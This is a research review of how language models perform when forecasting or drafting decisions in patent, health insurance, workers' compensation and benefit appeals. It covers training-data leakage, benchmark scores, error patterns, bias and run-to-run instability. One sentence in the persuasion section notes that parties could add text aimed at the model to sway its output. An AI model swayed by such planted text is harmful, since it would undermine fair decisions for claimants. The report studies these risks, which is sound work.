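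*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example of a model recalling an outcome it was supposed to predict. In a federal appeal called Hargress, a model told to use only information from before the ruling gave a probability of 0.00, which was exactly right, but all five of its supporting statements described the ruling itself. When a stricter method replaced them with earlier evidence, the probability rose to 0.15. That was still a good forecast, but the original certainty had come from knowing the answer. Hargress was an extreme case, and legal cases had less leakage on average than the other kinds of prediction in the study.

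A model can also state, as if from memory, things that did not happen. In a Social Security disability case in *TEMPO* (2026), the model was supposed to use nothing from after June 4, 2018. Three of its six pieces of evidence were dated later, and they described the claimant losing in two courts, although the claimant had won.

Asking a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is a weak safeguard. According to *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), such instructions work when the forbidden fact is itself the answer, but much less well when it is only a cause of the answer. An appeal could easily fall into the second group, since a model told to forget one ruling may still be influenced by later cases that followed it.

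A common check is to compare a model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. A drop suggests contamination, but the later cases may also have been harder or had a different mix of outcomes. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. *Test of Time* found none in eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months, which could mean that the models had not seen the older material or that seeing it made no measurable difference.

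### Who appeals, and when

Everyone in these datasets appealed, and people who appeal are not a random sample of those who receive a rejection. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026) describes Priest and Klein's model of lawsuits, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by enough to outweigh what they would save by settling. This happens most often in close cases, because both sides can predict the outcome of a clear one.

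The comparison with administrative appeals is loose, since a patent applicant can't settle with the examiner. But an applicant with a hopeless case may give up or amend the claims, and a patient may accept a denial because they are too ill to fight it. A model's accuracy on appealed cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for people who have not yet decided whether to appeal, who are the main users of a forecasting tool. Gartner warns that the health data covers only denials that reached an outside reviewer, mostly for people over 50 with commercial plans in New York and California.

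The law, medical evidence and coverage rules also change. The ruling in Desjardins has bound Board panels since 2025, after the last decision in *PILOT-Bench*, so a model that matches the Board's older section 101 decisions might be wrong about new ones. One of Gartner's cases concerns nerve damage linked to Covid-19 infection or vaccination, a dispute that could not have arisen before 2020.

Gartner divided the cases between training and testing at random, keeping the same balance of databases and outcomes in each part. A model tested on a 2021 dispute could therefore have trained on similar disputes from 2022. In real use, it could learn only from past disputes, and its forecasts would be least reliable for the first patients with a new kind of claim. *PILOT-Bench* avoids this problem because it does not train its models on the dataset, but its main results pool all the years.

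### What a sound test needs

A sound test gives the model the original filings. For a patent appeal, these are the appeal brief, the examiner's answer and any reply brief. For health insurance, they would include the denial letter and the patient's appeal. Researchers could get these health insurance filings only with help from regulators, insurers or patients.

Researchers who train a model on past cases should split the cases by date, as Lera and colleagues did with 102,721 US civil lawsuits. They trained their model on the earliest 80% and tested it on the latest 20%. At each stage of a lawsuit, the model could use only documents already filed, and the team removed everything from the date of the final outcome onwards. The similar cases used for comparison had all ended before the new case began. The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting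 the most common outcome. Some answers may still have leaked, because a large language model summarised the filings and its training data might have included the outcomes of some of the lawsuits.

Any database that a model can search needs the same care. Nevada's plan for its unemployment tool included retrieval from past appeals. If the state tests the tool on an old appeal and the referee's decision is in the database, the model could retrieve the answer. The test is fair only if the search excludes that decision and everything issued after it.

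Finally, the reviewing body should have decided the test cases after the model's training ended. *Reading or Remembering?* notes that effective cutoffs often differ from the dates developers report, so researchers need to leave a margin. A safer method is to record predictions while the appeals are still pending, because the decisions cannot yet be in any training data. This would be practical for patents, since the Board has recently issued about 445 decisions a month. A team that collected three months of newly briefed appeals could expect more than a thousand results within about a year.

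## How accurate are the predictions when compared with real decisions?

On patent appeals, the best of nine language models predicted the right outcome about 59% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing that the Board upheld the rejection. On health insurance appeals, a commercial language model did no better than always guessing "upheld", while small models trained on past cases got nearly three appeals in four right. Models scored highest, up to 88%, on disputed workers' compensation claims, but they were given facts that the deciding official had already settled.

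The large models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger ones now exist, and a current model might score considerably higher on the same cases. But some of the errors occurred because the models lacked necessary information, and a better model would not fix those.

### Patent appeals

In *PILOT-Bench*, Jang and colleagues asked nine models to choose the outcome of each of 15,482 appeals from the short list of six named outcomes plus "Others". The models had no training on the task and saw no solved examples. The team tried three versions of the input. The basic version gave the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings under separate labels, the second merged them into one text without saying who had argued what, and the third kept the labels and added the patent's claims. The table gives accuracy for each version and macro-F1 for the basic one.

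| Model | Basic | Merged | With claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 58.6% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 56.1% | 56.4% | 0.21 |
| Solar Pro 2 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| *Always "Affirmed"* | *53.5%* | *53.5%* | *53.5%* | *about 0.1* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 51.2% | 49.2% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.5% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6% | 52.3% | 47.4% | 0.16 |
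| Qwen3 8B | 47.3% | 41.6% | 46.1% | 0.17 |

With the basic input, o3 got about 800 more appeals right than a program that always prints "Affirmed". This lead is too large to be luck, but it is only five appeals in every hundred. Merging the two sides' positions and removing their labels raised it to almost seven in a hundred, so the change of layout accounted for about a quarter of o3's best lead. It is odd that o3 did better without knowing which side was speaking. Jang and colleagues suggest that the labels sometimes add unnecessary variability.

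The table omits two small open models because their scores are a poor measure of legal ability. Mistral 7B was right 7.3% of the time and T5Gemma 2B 2.5%, both worse than picking an outcome at random from the list. Mistral often wrote a sentence about the claims instead of choosing an outcome. The team used small open models because it had limited computing power, and it expects larger versions to do better.

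Counting those two, six of the nine models scored below the baseline, though they may still have had some skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro-F1 despite an accuracy of only 50.6%, so it must have found some of the less common outcomes while making more mistakes on upheld cases. Solar Pro 2, by contrast, seems to have answered "Affirmed" nearly every time, since its weighted-F1 of 0.39 is close to the 0.37 that a model would get by always giving that answer. Gemini would be more useful than Solar for sorting a queue, although it is less accurate.

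Even Gemini's macro-F1 is low, because the models consistently had trouble predicting the rare outcomes. "Affirmed", "Reversed" and "Affirmed-in-Part" account for 94% of the appeals. This is also why using a longer list of 23 outcomes did not lower plain accuracy. On that list, o3 scored 59.2% with the basic input and 60.9% with the merged input.

The baseline accuracy from always guessing "upheld" also changes over time. It is about 60% for the recent appeals in USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics May 31, 2026* (2026), which matches o3's accuracy on the older appeals. Part of the difference between the baselines arises because *PILOT-Bench* lists affirmances with a new ground of rejection separately and the USPTO's summary does not.

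Adding the patent's claims lowered accuracy for eight of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained a tenth of a point, o3 lost less than one point, and GPT-4o lost 20. Jang and colleagues think the extra text distracted the models from the arguments. Length alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's fall, since the average input was under 5,000 tokens, which is short for a commercial model. The added claims may also have differed from those on appeal, because the USPTO normally publishes an application with its claims as first filed, and applicants often amend them before they appeal.

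The claims reduced accuracy more in a second task, where the models had to name the procedural rules that the Board would cite. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 63% to 0.4%, and Claude's from 49% to 20%. GPT-4o's drop to almost zero looks more like a failure to stick to the task than a gap in legal knowledge.

In a third task, the models had to name the legal grounds in dispute, such as obviousness. The five commercial models and the small Qwen3 8B each named the exact set in 55.6% to 59.6% of appeals. Since models of such different ability scored almost the same, flaws in the test, such as wrong labels or sentences missing from the input, may be limiting their scores. The paper's abstract makes the gap look much wider because it compares micro-F1 scores above 0.75 for the commercial models with a score of about 0.56 for Qwen, which is Qwen's exact-match score rather than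 its micro-F1 of 0.77.

### Health insurance appeals

Gartner tested four models on 9,745 appeals from New York and California. Outside reviewers had upheld 5,177 of the denials (53.1%) and overturned 4,393 wholly or in part. The other 175 were labeled "insufficient" because their descriptions were too vague.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Always "upheld"* | | *53.1%* | *0.23* |
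| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 53.2% | 0.40 |
| Legal-BERT (small) | 35 million | 70.7% | 0.70 |
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 73.3% | 0.73 |
| ClinicalBERT | 135 million | 74.0% | 0.72 |

GPT-4o mini, a low-cost OpenAI model from July 2024, predicted almost exactly as many appeals correctly as always guessing "upheld" would have. The three BERT models, which are far smaller, were 17 to 21 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o mini.

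The main reason is probably training. Gartner trained the small models on about 64,000 appeals from the same three databases, whereas GPT-4o mini received an explanation of the task and two examples. A small model can learn from so many cases how often reviewers overturn denials of a particular drug or operation, without needing to learn why. If reviewers overturn four in five denials of a hepatitis C drug, a model that associates the drug's name with "overturned" will be right four times in five. GPT-4o mini might have more information about the disease but none about how reviewers in California usually rule.

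Two features of the dataset may also have helped the small models. First, some of the descriptions still contain traces of the reviewer's opinion, and a model can learn which of these phrases go with which outcome from thousands of examples but can hardly do so from two. Second, a DistilBERT model assigned the "insufficient" label, so another DistilBERT model could easily reproduce its decisions. This second feature can hardly affect accuracy, because the label covers under 2% of the cases, but the label accounts for a third of macro-F1.

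Models pretrained on medical or legal text showed little or no advantage over the general-purpose DistilBERT. ClinicalBERT, pretrained on medical text before Gartner trained it on appeals, beat DistilBERT by less than a point. Legal-BERT, pretrained on legal text, came last of the three, although it was also the smallest.

These results don't show that small models judge insurance disputes better than large ones. Gartner calls the choice of models "essentially arbitrary" and offers the scores as a starting point for other researchers. It would be fairer to train a large model on the same 64,000 appeals, or at least to include in its prompt how often reviewers had overturned similar denials.

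### Workers' compensation

Employees hurt at work in the United States claim benefits from their employer's insurer, and if the insurer refuses, they can take the dispute to a state body. In North Carolina, a deputy commissioner of the Industrial Commission hears the evidence and decides. *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, published in the actuarial journal *Variance* in January 2026, uses 15,406 of these decisions from 1990 to 2024.

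The researchers ran the same experiment with two inputs. One was the list of issues for the hearing, such as whether the worker had an accident that the law covers. They consider these issues known to the worker even before hiring a lawyer. The other was the findings of fact, the part of the decision in which the deputy commissioner sets out the evidence and what it established. The findings are about 15 times as long as the list of issues.

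The team gave eight language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and OpenAI's o4-mini, a short instruction to predict whether the worker had won. It compared them with older text methods, which turn each document into numbers and train a classifier on 80% of the cases. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 20% (1,221 cases for the issues and 2,845 for the findings).

| Input | Always "worker won" | Language models, untrained | Older methods, trained |
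|---|---|---|---|
| Issues only | 63.2% | 38% to 55% | 63% to 69% |
| Findings of fact | 64.5% | 77% to 88% | 65% to 77% |

When given only the issues, every language model did worse than a baseline that always guessed that the worker won. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right only 38% of the time because it predicted that the worker would lose in nearly every case. The older methods had learned from their training cases that workers usually win, and the best of them beat that baseline by six points.

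The researchers also tried 17 different instructions on three of the models, and the results show how little the issues helped the models predict outcomes. With the standard instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right in 53% of cases. Its best score, 65%, came from a deliberately misleading prompt that asked whether the sentiment of the text was positive and then stated, "The plaintiff won the case." That sentence pushed the model towards predicting wins, and because most workers do win, its accuracy rose without it learning anything about the individual disputes.

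When given the findings of fact, the language models averaged 84% accuracy, and the best, GPT-4.1 mini, reached 88%. The older methods improved much less, to 77% at best. This is good evidence that a language model can follow a long account of a dispute and work out which result it supports, without training on such cases.

The result is weaker evidence that a model can forecast a dispute, because the deputy commissioner writes the findings after the hearing, having decided which witnesses and doctors to believe. If the findings state that a worker's back pain began with a fall at work, the deputy commissioner may already have settled the hardest question. The paper treats the findings as if they existed before the hearing, so that both sides could use them to predict the result. It also suggests that routine incident reports would serve the same purpose early in a claim. The researchers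 did not test this, and an incident report from the employer might give only the employer's account.

Combining the models did not improve accuracy. The eight models' majority vote on the findings matched the real result in 85.8% of cases, slightly below the best single model's 87.1% on the same cases. Voting corrects errors only when the models make different ones, so these models, from four companies, must often have made the same errors. Telling them to reason step by step also made little difference. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave almost identical accuracy, though this consistency does not show that the predictions were correct.

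### A human reference point

A score of 59% or 74% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a lawyer who had read the same text. The closest comparison uses cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, a first-instance court, and models that are now obsolete.

Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, asked two doctoral researchers in employment law to predict the results of 1,371 tribunal cases. Each researcher judged every case separately, choosing between "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". For each case, they read an average of 88 words of facts and 34 words on the claims, which GPT-4 Turbo had extracted from the finished judgment. They marked the predictions they had little confidence in, usually because the text left out too much or the claims were complicated.

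These predictions gave the team a baseline for its models. They measure how much a specialist can tell from a summary, not how well that person would decide the case. A tribunal judge hears witnesses, reads documents and can ask questions when something is unclear, while the two researchers had only a paragraph. If people who know the law well cannot tell from a summary who won, the summary may not contain enough information.

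Xie and colleagues found the same pattern as Gartner. They trained two small models, BERT and T5, on 11,838 tribunal cases, and both outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had not been trained on those cases. Adding solved examples to the prompt, including some with the same type of claim, could improve the large models' predictions. This supports the idea that the large models did worse partly because they lacked information about how the tribunal usually rules.

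### Better models or better evidence?

The North Carolina study allows a rough comparison between improving the model and improving the input. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends heavily on how often a model predicts wins. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of actual wins and the share of actual losses that a model predicts correctly, so tossing a coin scores 50%.

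| Model | Issues only | Findings of fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 87% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with one of the two newer models added seven or eight points, whether the input was the issues or the findings. Giving the same model the findings instead of the issues added about 29. The larger gain overstates the value of ordinary evidence, because the findings include the official's conclusions about that evidence. Still, the newest model scored far lower with the issues alone than the oldest did with the findings.

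Stronger models should avoid several of the faults seen in these tests. They are much less likely to ignore the list of permitted answers, as Mistral 7B did, or to fail when the input includes irrelevant text. They should also be better at the technical part of an argument, such as whether two inventions really work in the same way. On patent appeals, OpenAI's models improved from 50.5% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 58.6% with o3, released in April 2025. It is not known how far that improvement has continued, but running *PILOT-Bench* on current models would show this and would cost little.

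A lack of information about the usual outcome is even easier to fix. A developer can put the reviewing body's past overturn rates in the prompt, or train the model on past cases. This would raise accuracy, but partly by making the model follow the averages, which does not help a person whose case is unusual.

Missing evidence sets a limit that no model can pass. Suppose many appeals have exactly the same description and reviewers overturn a share *p* of them. The best possible strategy is to predict the more common outcome every time, which gives an accuracy of

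max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

on those appeals. For example, 50 patients might write only that an insurer refused to pay for a hospital stay, and reviewers might overturn half of those denials. Another 50 might ask for a drug whose denials reviewers overturn 80% of the time. A perfect forecaster would expect to get 25 of the first group and 40 of the second right, or 65 out of 100. Researchers do not know where this limit lies for the real datasets, so they cannot say how much of the 26% that ClinicalBERT got wrong was avoidable.

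Gartner gives several reasons why the limit on accuracy for health insurance is probably well below 100%. The rules depend on the type of insurance, which a description may not state. The outcome may also depend on the contract or the patient's medical history. Gartner says the descriptions are never detailed enough to decide an appeal and sometimes lack the detail needed to predict its outcome.

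Some of the missing material is public, and a system could look it up. Gartner collected 8,311 documents, including laws, official guidance and coverage rules, partly for this purpose, but the models in the test did not search them. *PILOT-Bench* has a similar gap. Most patent appeals concern whether an invention is new or obvious compared with earlier ones. The dataset links many appeals to the earlier patents in dispute, but none of the three inputs includes the text of those patents, so the models had to rely on what the two sides said about them. A strong model that could read the earlier patents might do much better.

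Other evidence is private, such as medical records, or does not exist until the hearing. An unemployment appeal may depend on how a manager answers a referee's question about a dismissal. No person or model can reliably predict that answer from the claim form.

Nevada's tool drafts its ruling after the hearing, so it has more information than a forecaster. However, it also has to write its own findings of fact, which the models in the North Carolina study received from the official. The 88% score therefore covers only the last part of the job. None of these studies tested models on unemployment, tax, immigration or Social Security appeals. To get a relevant figure, an agency would have to give the model the complete record of past hearings, without the findings, and compare its results with the referees' decisions.

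## Which errors do the systems make, and whom do they hurt?

Language models wrongly allow some appeals and wrongly refuse others, but two recent tests found that they refuse appeals too readily. They also fail to recognise when an appeal should succeed in part, cite law that does not exist or does not apply, and sometimes change their answer when nothing relevant has changed. Some of these errors probably do the most harm to people who have no lawyer or whose cases are rare in the available data.

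### Refusing too readily

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PatRe*, tested ten language models, first as patent examiners and then as applicants' attorneys, on the records of 480 recent US patents. The records contain 1,075 office actions, the formal letters in which examiners allow or reject claims. In the examiner's role, a model wrote the office action from the claims and, in some versions of the test, a set of earlier patents. Examination comes before any appeal, but the legal grounds are the same.

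The highest accuracy in choosing the type of decision was about 53%, while always allowing the claims would have scored 45%. When an application deserved a patent, the models often invented a conflict with earlier inventions and rejected it. They also alleged legal defects that the real examiner had not found:

| Legal ground | Invented defects | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility (section 101) | 72.8% | 48.8% |
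| Novelty (section 102) | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Obviousness (section 103) | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Clarity and description (section 112) | 60.0% | 19.9% |

For each ground of rejection, the missed-defect rate is the share of the examiner's rejections that the model failed to make. For eligibility, the rate is based on only 55 examiner rejections.

The invented-defect rate counts grounds that the model alleged and the examiner did not, but Wang and colleagues do not state the denominator. If 72.8% is the share of the models' eligibility rejections that were baseless, a typical model made about 75 baseless ones. If it is the share of office actions without an eligibility problem in which a model alleged one, the number is about 740. The smaller number fits the other results better. It implies that about 47% of all the grounds the models alleged were real, while the larger number implies 27%, and individual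 models scored from 39% to 58% on a similar measure.

Both rates are calculated as if the examiner were correct, although the Board overturns nearly 40% of appealed rejections at least in part. The test may also exaggerate the models' tendency to reject, because almost every application in it ended in a patent and the instructions listed the grounds for rejection to consider. Most of the models were small or are now old.

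Some of the rejections had nothing to do with the application. In one example, a model rejected the claims for an extendable support leg because the application's description was too vague, although it had received only the claims and not the description. In a later round, the model noted that the applicant had cancelled claims 1 to 12, then rejected claims 1 to 10.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that models wrongly refused some applicants under rules that contain exceptions to exceptions. They work for Aethis, a company whose rule-checking software did better than the models in the same tests. One test used an invented law on spacecraft crews, which required applicants to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over were exempt unless the mission was orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours was exempt whatever their age.

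In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 such cases correctly. In all seven mistakes, it refused someone who qualified, such as a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. GPT-5.4 got every case right, and neither model made a mistake on two sets of real UK citizenship rules with a simpler structure. The failure is narrow, but benefit law often has the more complex structure. For example, a worker who quits usually loses unemployment benefits unless they had a good reason, and that exception may have its own conditions.

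Models do not all err in the same direction. In a small test on health insurance denials, the models leaned towards overturning the denials, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted that nearly every worker would lose in the North Carolina injury claims. An agency would have to measure the direction of error for its own model, instructions and cases.

### Better at arguing than at judging

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the examiner's real office action and asked them to write the applicant's reply. Another language model graded the documents from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini averaged 4.9 as an examiner when given the relevant earlier patents, and 9.2 as the applicant's attorney. Three doctoral students in intellectual property graded a sample without knowing which model had written what. They also preferred the replies, but for the strongest models the gap was narrower. Both the students and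 the grading model gave DeepSeek V3.2 a 4.3 as an examiner, but the students gave it 5.1 as an attorney and the grading model gave it 8.4.

Part of the gap comes from the task, because an examiner has to find the faults, while an attorney only has to answer those alleged in the office action. An attorney's reply can also be strong without being right. The same models rejected too much when they were told to be examiners, so the result does not mean that they favour applicants. They seem to adopt whichever role the instructions assign.

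A reviewing body has a different job, choosing between two written arguments. That should be easier for a model than searching for faults, but the model might choose the better-written one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of various models then decided who should win.

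The experiment assigned the writers to the two sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the writing would have favoured each writer half the time. When large commercial models were the judges, the most persuasive writer beat the least persuasive one in roughly 66% to 79% of trials. Some of this advantage is proper, since a good argument can draw attention to a point of law. But giving the writers a summary of the arguments from the real case narrowed the gap only slightly, so the weaker writer probably didn't lose mainly because it had missed a point. Human judges did not take the same test, and might also have favoured the better writer.

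The parties to a real appeal write much of the model's input, and each can try to influence its output by arguing well or by adding text aimed at the model. An employer's lawyer is likely to be better at this than a dismissed worker writing alone.

### Partial wins and missing documents

The models in *PILOT-Bench* did badly on the less common outcomes, and a partial win is less common than a full win or a loss. If a draft upholds every rejection when the applicant should have won in part, the applicant loses claims they should have kept.

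The health insurance data cannot reveal this error because Gartner put full and partial overturns in one category. Suppose a patient asks for 30 days of hospital care and the reviewer grants 10. A prediction of "overturned" counts as correct, even if the patient took it to mean that the insurer would pay for all 30 days.

The reasons given for a refusal can also be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes an applicant who fails three requirements but is told of only one. The applicant may fix that problem, apply again and be refused again, losing time and benefits. The paper recommends that an explanation name every reason, or at least state that there are others.

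A model can also decide without part of the file, as Nevada's tool did in testing. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and treated files the model could not read or process as a separate category of error. About 76% of the checks needed no human attention because they were either correct or obviously wrong.

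An unreadable file does little damage if the software reports it, but if the software silently skips it, whoever relied on that document loses the benefit of it. This probably happens more often to people who send photographs of letters than to companies that send clean digital records.

### Law that does not exist or does not apply

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents from 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 of the court cases the models cited. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, invented 6.57%. These figures count only cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the reference, so they leave out real cases that the models misquoted or misdescribed.

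Statutes seem to be easier to cite correctly. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, 13 commercial models invented almost no sections of statutes even when they answered from memory, but some small open models invented up to 24% of the sections they cited. This matters to an agency that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep files private. Benefit appeals depend heavily on statutes and regulations, and simple software can check every section number in a draft against an official list.

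That kind of check does not catch a real authority that fails to support the point. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models an excerpt from a US court opinion and asked what the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, inexpensive models running with little reasoning, so a stronger model might do much better.

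Citing a real authority for something it does not support is also common in actual courts. Demir refers to a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and 933 of them include this error. A few of the listed documents are judges' own orders.

A model may also apply the current version of a law to events that an older version governs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, studied Chinese civil disputes from around 2021, when the Civil Code replaced several older statutes. Courts decided all the disputes after the change, but the old law still governed some of them because of when the events had happened. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the applicable provisions in the right version. On a scale from 0 to 1, all nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when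 the old law did.

When the models saw a provision on its own, they identified which version it came from at least 88% of the time, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their errors. A reminder to consider the timing of events raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42. Newer models also improved, but without the reminder, the best score from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families was only 0.41. An appeals agency could have the same problem after any change in benefit rules, because backlogged cases may still depend on the old rules.

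People without a lawyer are the least able to notice these errors. Liu and colleagues point out that they usually cannot search commercial legal databases and often do not know that a model can make up a case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that their own wording may make errors more likely, because a model may accept their mistaken ideas about the law and base its answer on them. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a conjecture.

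### The same case, a different answer

Two people with identical cases should get the same result. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put each of 500 legal disputes to three models repeatedly in identical wording. The models gave inconsistent answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the disputes. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and the inconsistency appeared even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found that the models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

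These were hard cases from federal appeals courts, in which the judges had disagreed. When an appeal has an obvious answer, the system's answer should change far less often between runs. The outcome of a close appeal could still depend on which run the agency used, and a claimant who sees only one draft could not tell.

Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which the two parties and their arguments appeared. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial ones. The lower figures may reflect random variation between runs rather than the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11% of trials, but when given no arguments, it gave its usual answer only about 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases. The effect looks real for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its answer in 18% of trials, while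 the same calculation gives only 3% to 6% for identical runs.

Emotional wording seems to have little effect on the systems' decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found almost no effect on decisions that follow set rules, although there were small changes in emotional legal and immigration cases. People are usually more susceptible. Mock jurors, for example, are influenced by evidence they have been told to ignore. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated a mock-appeal experiment on several newer models and found that a sympathetic party affected some of them, but not always in the same direction. An agency that replaced its model could therefore change which appellants benefit from a moving story.

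Results can also change over time. Between March and April 2026, most of Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes on the spacecraft rules disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. Because the change came without notice, an applicant wrongly refused in March would have had no reason to try again. An update could also introduce new mistakes into a system that had passed its tests.

Taking the most common answer from several runs removes only random mistakes. When Simpson and colleagues ran Claude ten times on each of the seven cases it had got wrong, it gave the wrong answer all 70 times.

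### Differences between groups of appellants

A system can work badly for one group without its overall accuracy showing it. Suppose a health insurance model is right in 76% of cases from a group that makes up nine-tenths of the data, and in 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 73.4%, about the same as that of Gartner's best models.

Nobody can do this calculation properly for Gartner's data, which has little information about patients' race, ethnicity or income. Gartner expects the models to work best for the older, commercially insured New Yorkers and Californians who make up most of the data. A child in another state who is on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, differs from the typical patient in age, insurance and the rules that govern the appeal. The model might underestimate or overestimate that child's chance of winning, and either mistake would barely affect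 the test results.

Other experiments test directly for bias. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits than to tell men, although gender is irrelevant to eligibility. On legal questions, Llama 3 tended to favour women and non-binary people instead. A system that seems fair on one kind of question may therefore be unfair on another.

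Names can have a much larger effect. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added deposits from various people and companies to a bank statement and asked which could be of foreign origin. Seven models chose 15.7% of the deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. Four of the models chose every deposit with an Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin name. The wording "could be" invited speculation, and a mortgage is not a benefit claim. But many benefit programmes check income and residence, so a claimant whose relatives have non-English names might face extra questions about ordinary transfers.

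An agency could easily adapt the test by taking old appeals, changing only the names or the writing style, and counting how often the draft decision changes. It would also need to run the unchanged appeals twice, to separate bias from the ordinary variation between identical runs.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose a state has 1,000 unemployment appeals, each over a claim worth $5,000. The agency was right to refuse benefits in 600 of them and wrong in 400. Two hypothetical systems each decide 900 appeals correctly. All of the first system's errors uphold wrong refusals, and all of the second's overturn correct ones.

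| | Too strict | Too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong refusals upheld | 100 | 0 |
| Right refusals overturned | 0 | 100 |
| Benefits withheld from people entitled to them | $500,000 | $0 |
| Benefits paid to people not entitled to them | $0 | $500,000 |

The two systems' mistakes involve equal sums but cause unequal harm. With the strict system, 100 people who are out of work each lose $5,000 and may fall behind on their rent. The state's accounts look better because these mistakes save it money. With the generous system, a public fund bears the loss and no single person loses their income. However, people can still be harmed if the state later finds the mistake and demands back money they have already spent.

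The chance of correction also differs. A wrongly refused claimant has to appeal again. If 20 of the 100 appeal and 15 win, the other 85 errors stand. A claimant who wrongly wins has no reason to appeal, but the former employer may. If employers get eight of the 100 decisions reversed, 92 errors stand. An agency that judged its system by successful further appeals would see an error rate of 1.5% in the first case and 0.8% in the second, though the real rate was 10% in both. To estimate the real rate, it would have to check a random sample of decisions both for and against claimants.

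Further appeals also require the person harmed by a mistake to work to correct it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), discussing a hypothetical welfare system, argues that an agency should not shift too much of this burden onto applicants.

A score can take unequal harm into account. Demir gives a wrong citation *k* times the weight of an unnecessary check by a person. Adapted to appeals, the cost of a system's mistakes would be

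*k* × (wrong refusals upheld) + (right refusals overturned)

where *k* is how many times worse it is to uphold a wrong refusal. If *k* is 5, the strict system scores 500 and the generous one 100.

The choice of *k* can reverse a decision about which system to use. Simpson and colleagues tried a new instruction to reduce wrongful refusals on the spacecraft rules. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. By the formula, the new instruction is still an improvement if a wrongful refusal is at least seven times as bad as a wrongful approval.

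No single value of *k* would suit every kind of appeal. Gartner distinguishes between patients who have already been treated, who lose money if an appeal is wrongly abandoned, and those still waiting for treatment, who may go without care. For patents, *k* could even be below 1, because an applicant who wrongly loses can go to court or pay to continue before the examiner, while a wrongly granted patent can restrict every competitor in the field. Demir knew of no measured value of *k* for legal research and tried 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. For appeals, the value depends on how a society weighs a payment wrongly refused against one wrongly made. An agency that reports only accuracy in effect sets *k* to 1, giving both errors equal weight.

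## If reviewers disagree, what counts as a correct prediction?

The accuracy tests described so far count a prediction as correct if it matches what the reviewing body decided. But the decision can depend heavily on which official hears the case. A model may therefore assess an appeal correctly and still fail to match the decision, or match it by repeating an official's mistake.

When two officials read the same complete file and disagree, no extra fact will settle the case. Missing information is a different problem. Gartner gives the example of a patient who has not said which insurance they have, and whose appeal would succeed under Medicare but fail under New York Medicaid. Knowing the patient's insurance would settle that case.

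### How much depends on who decides

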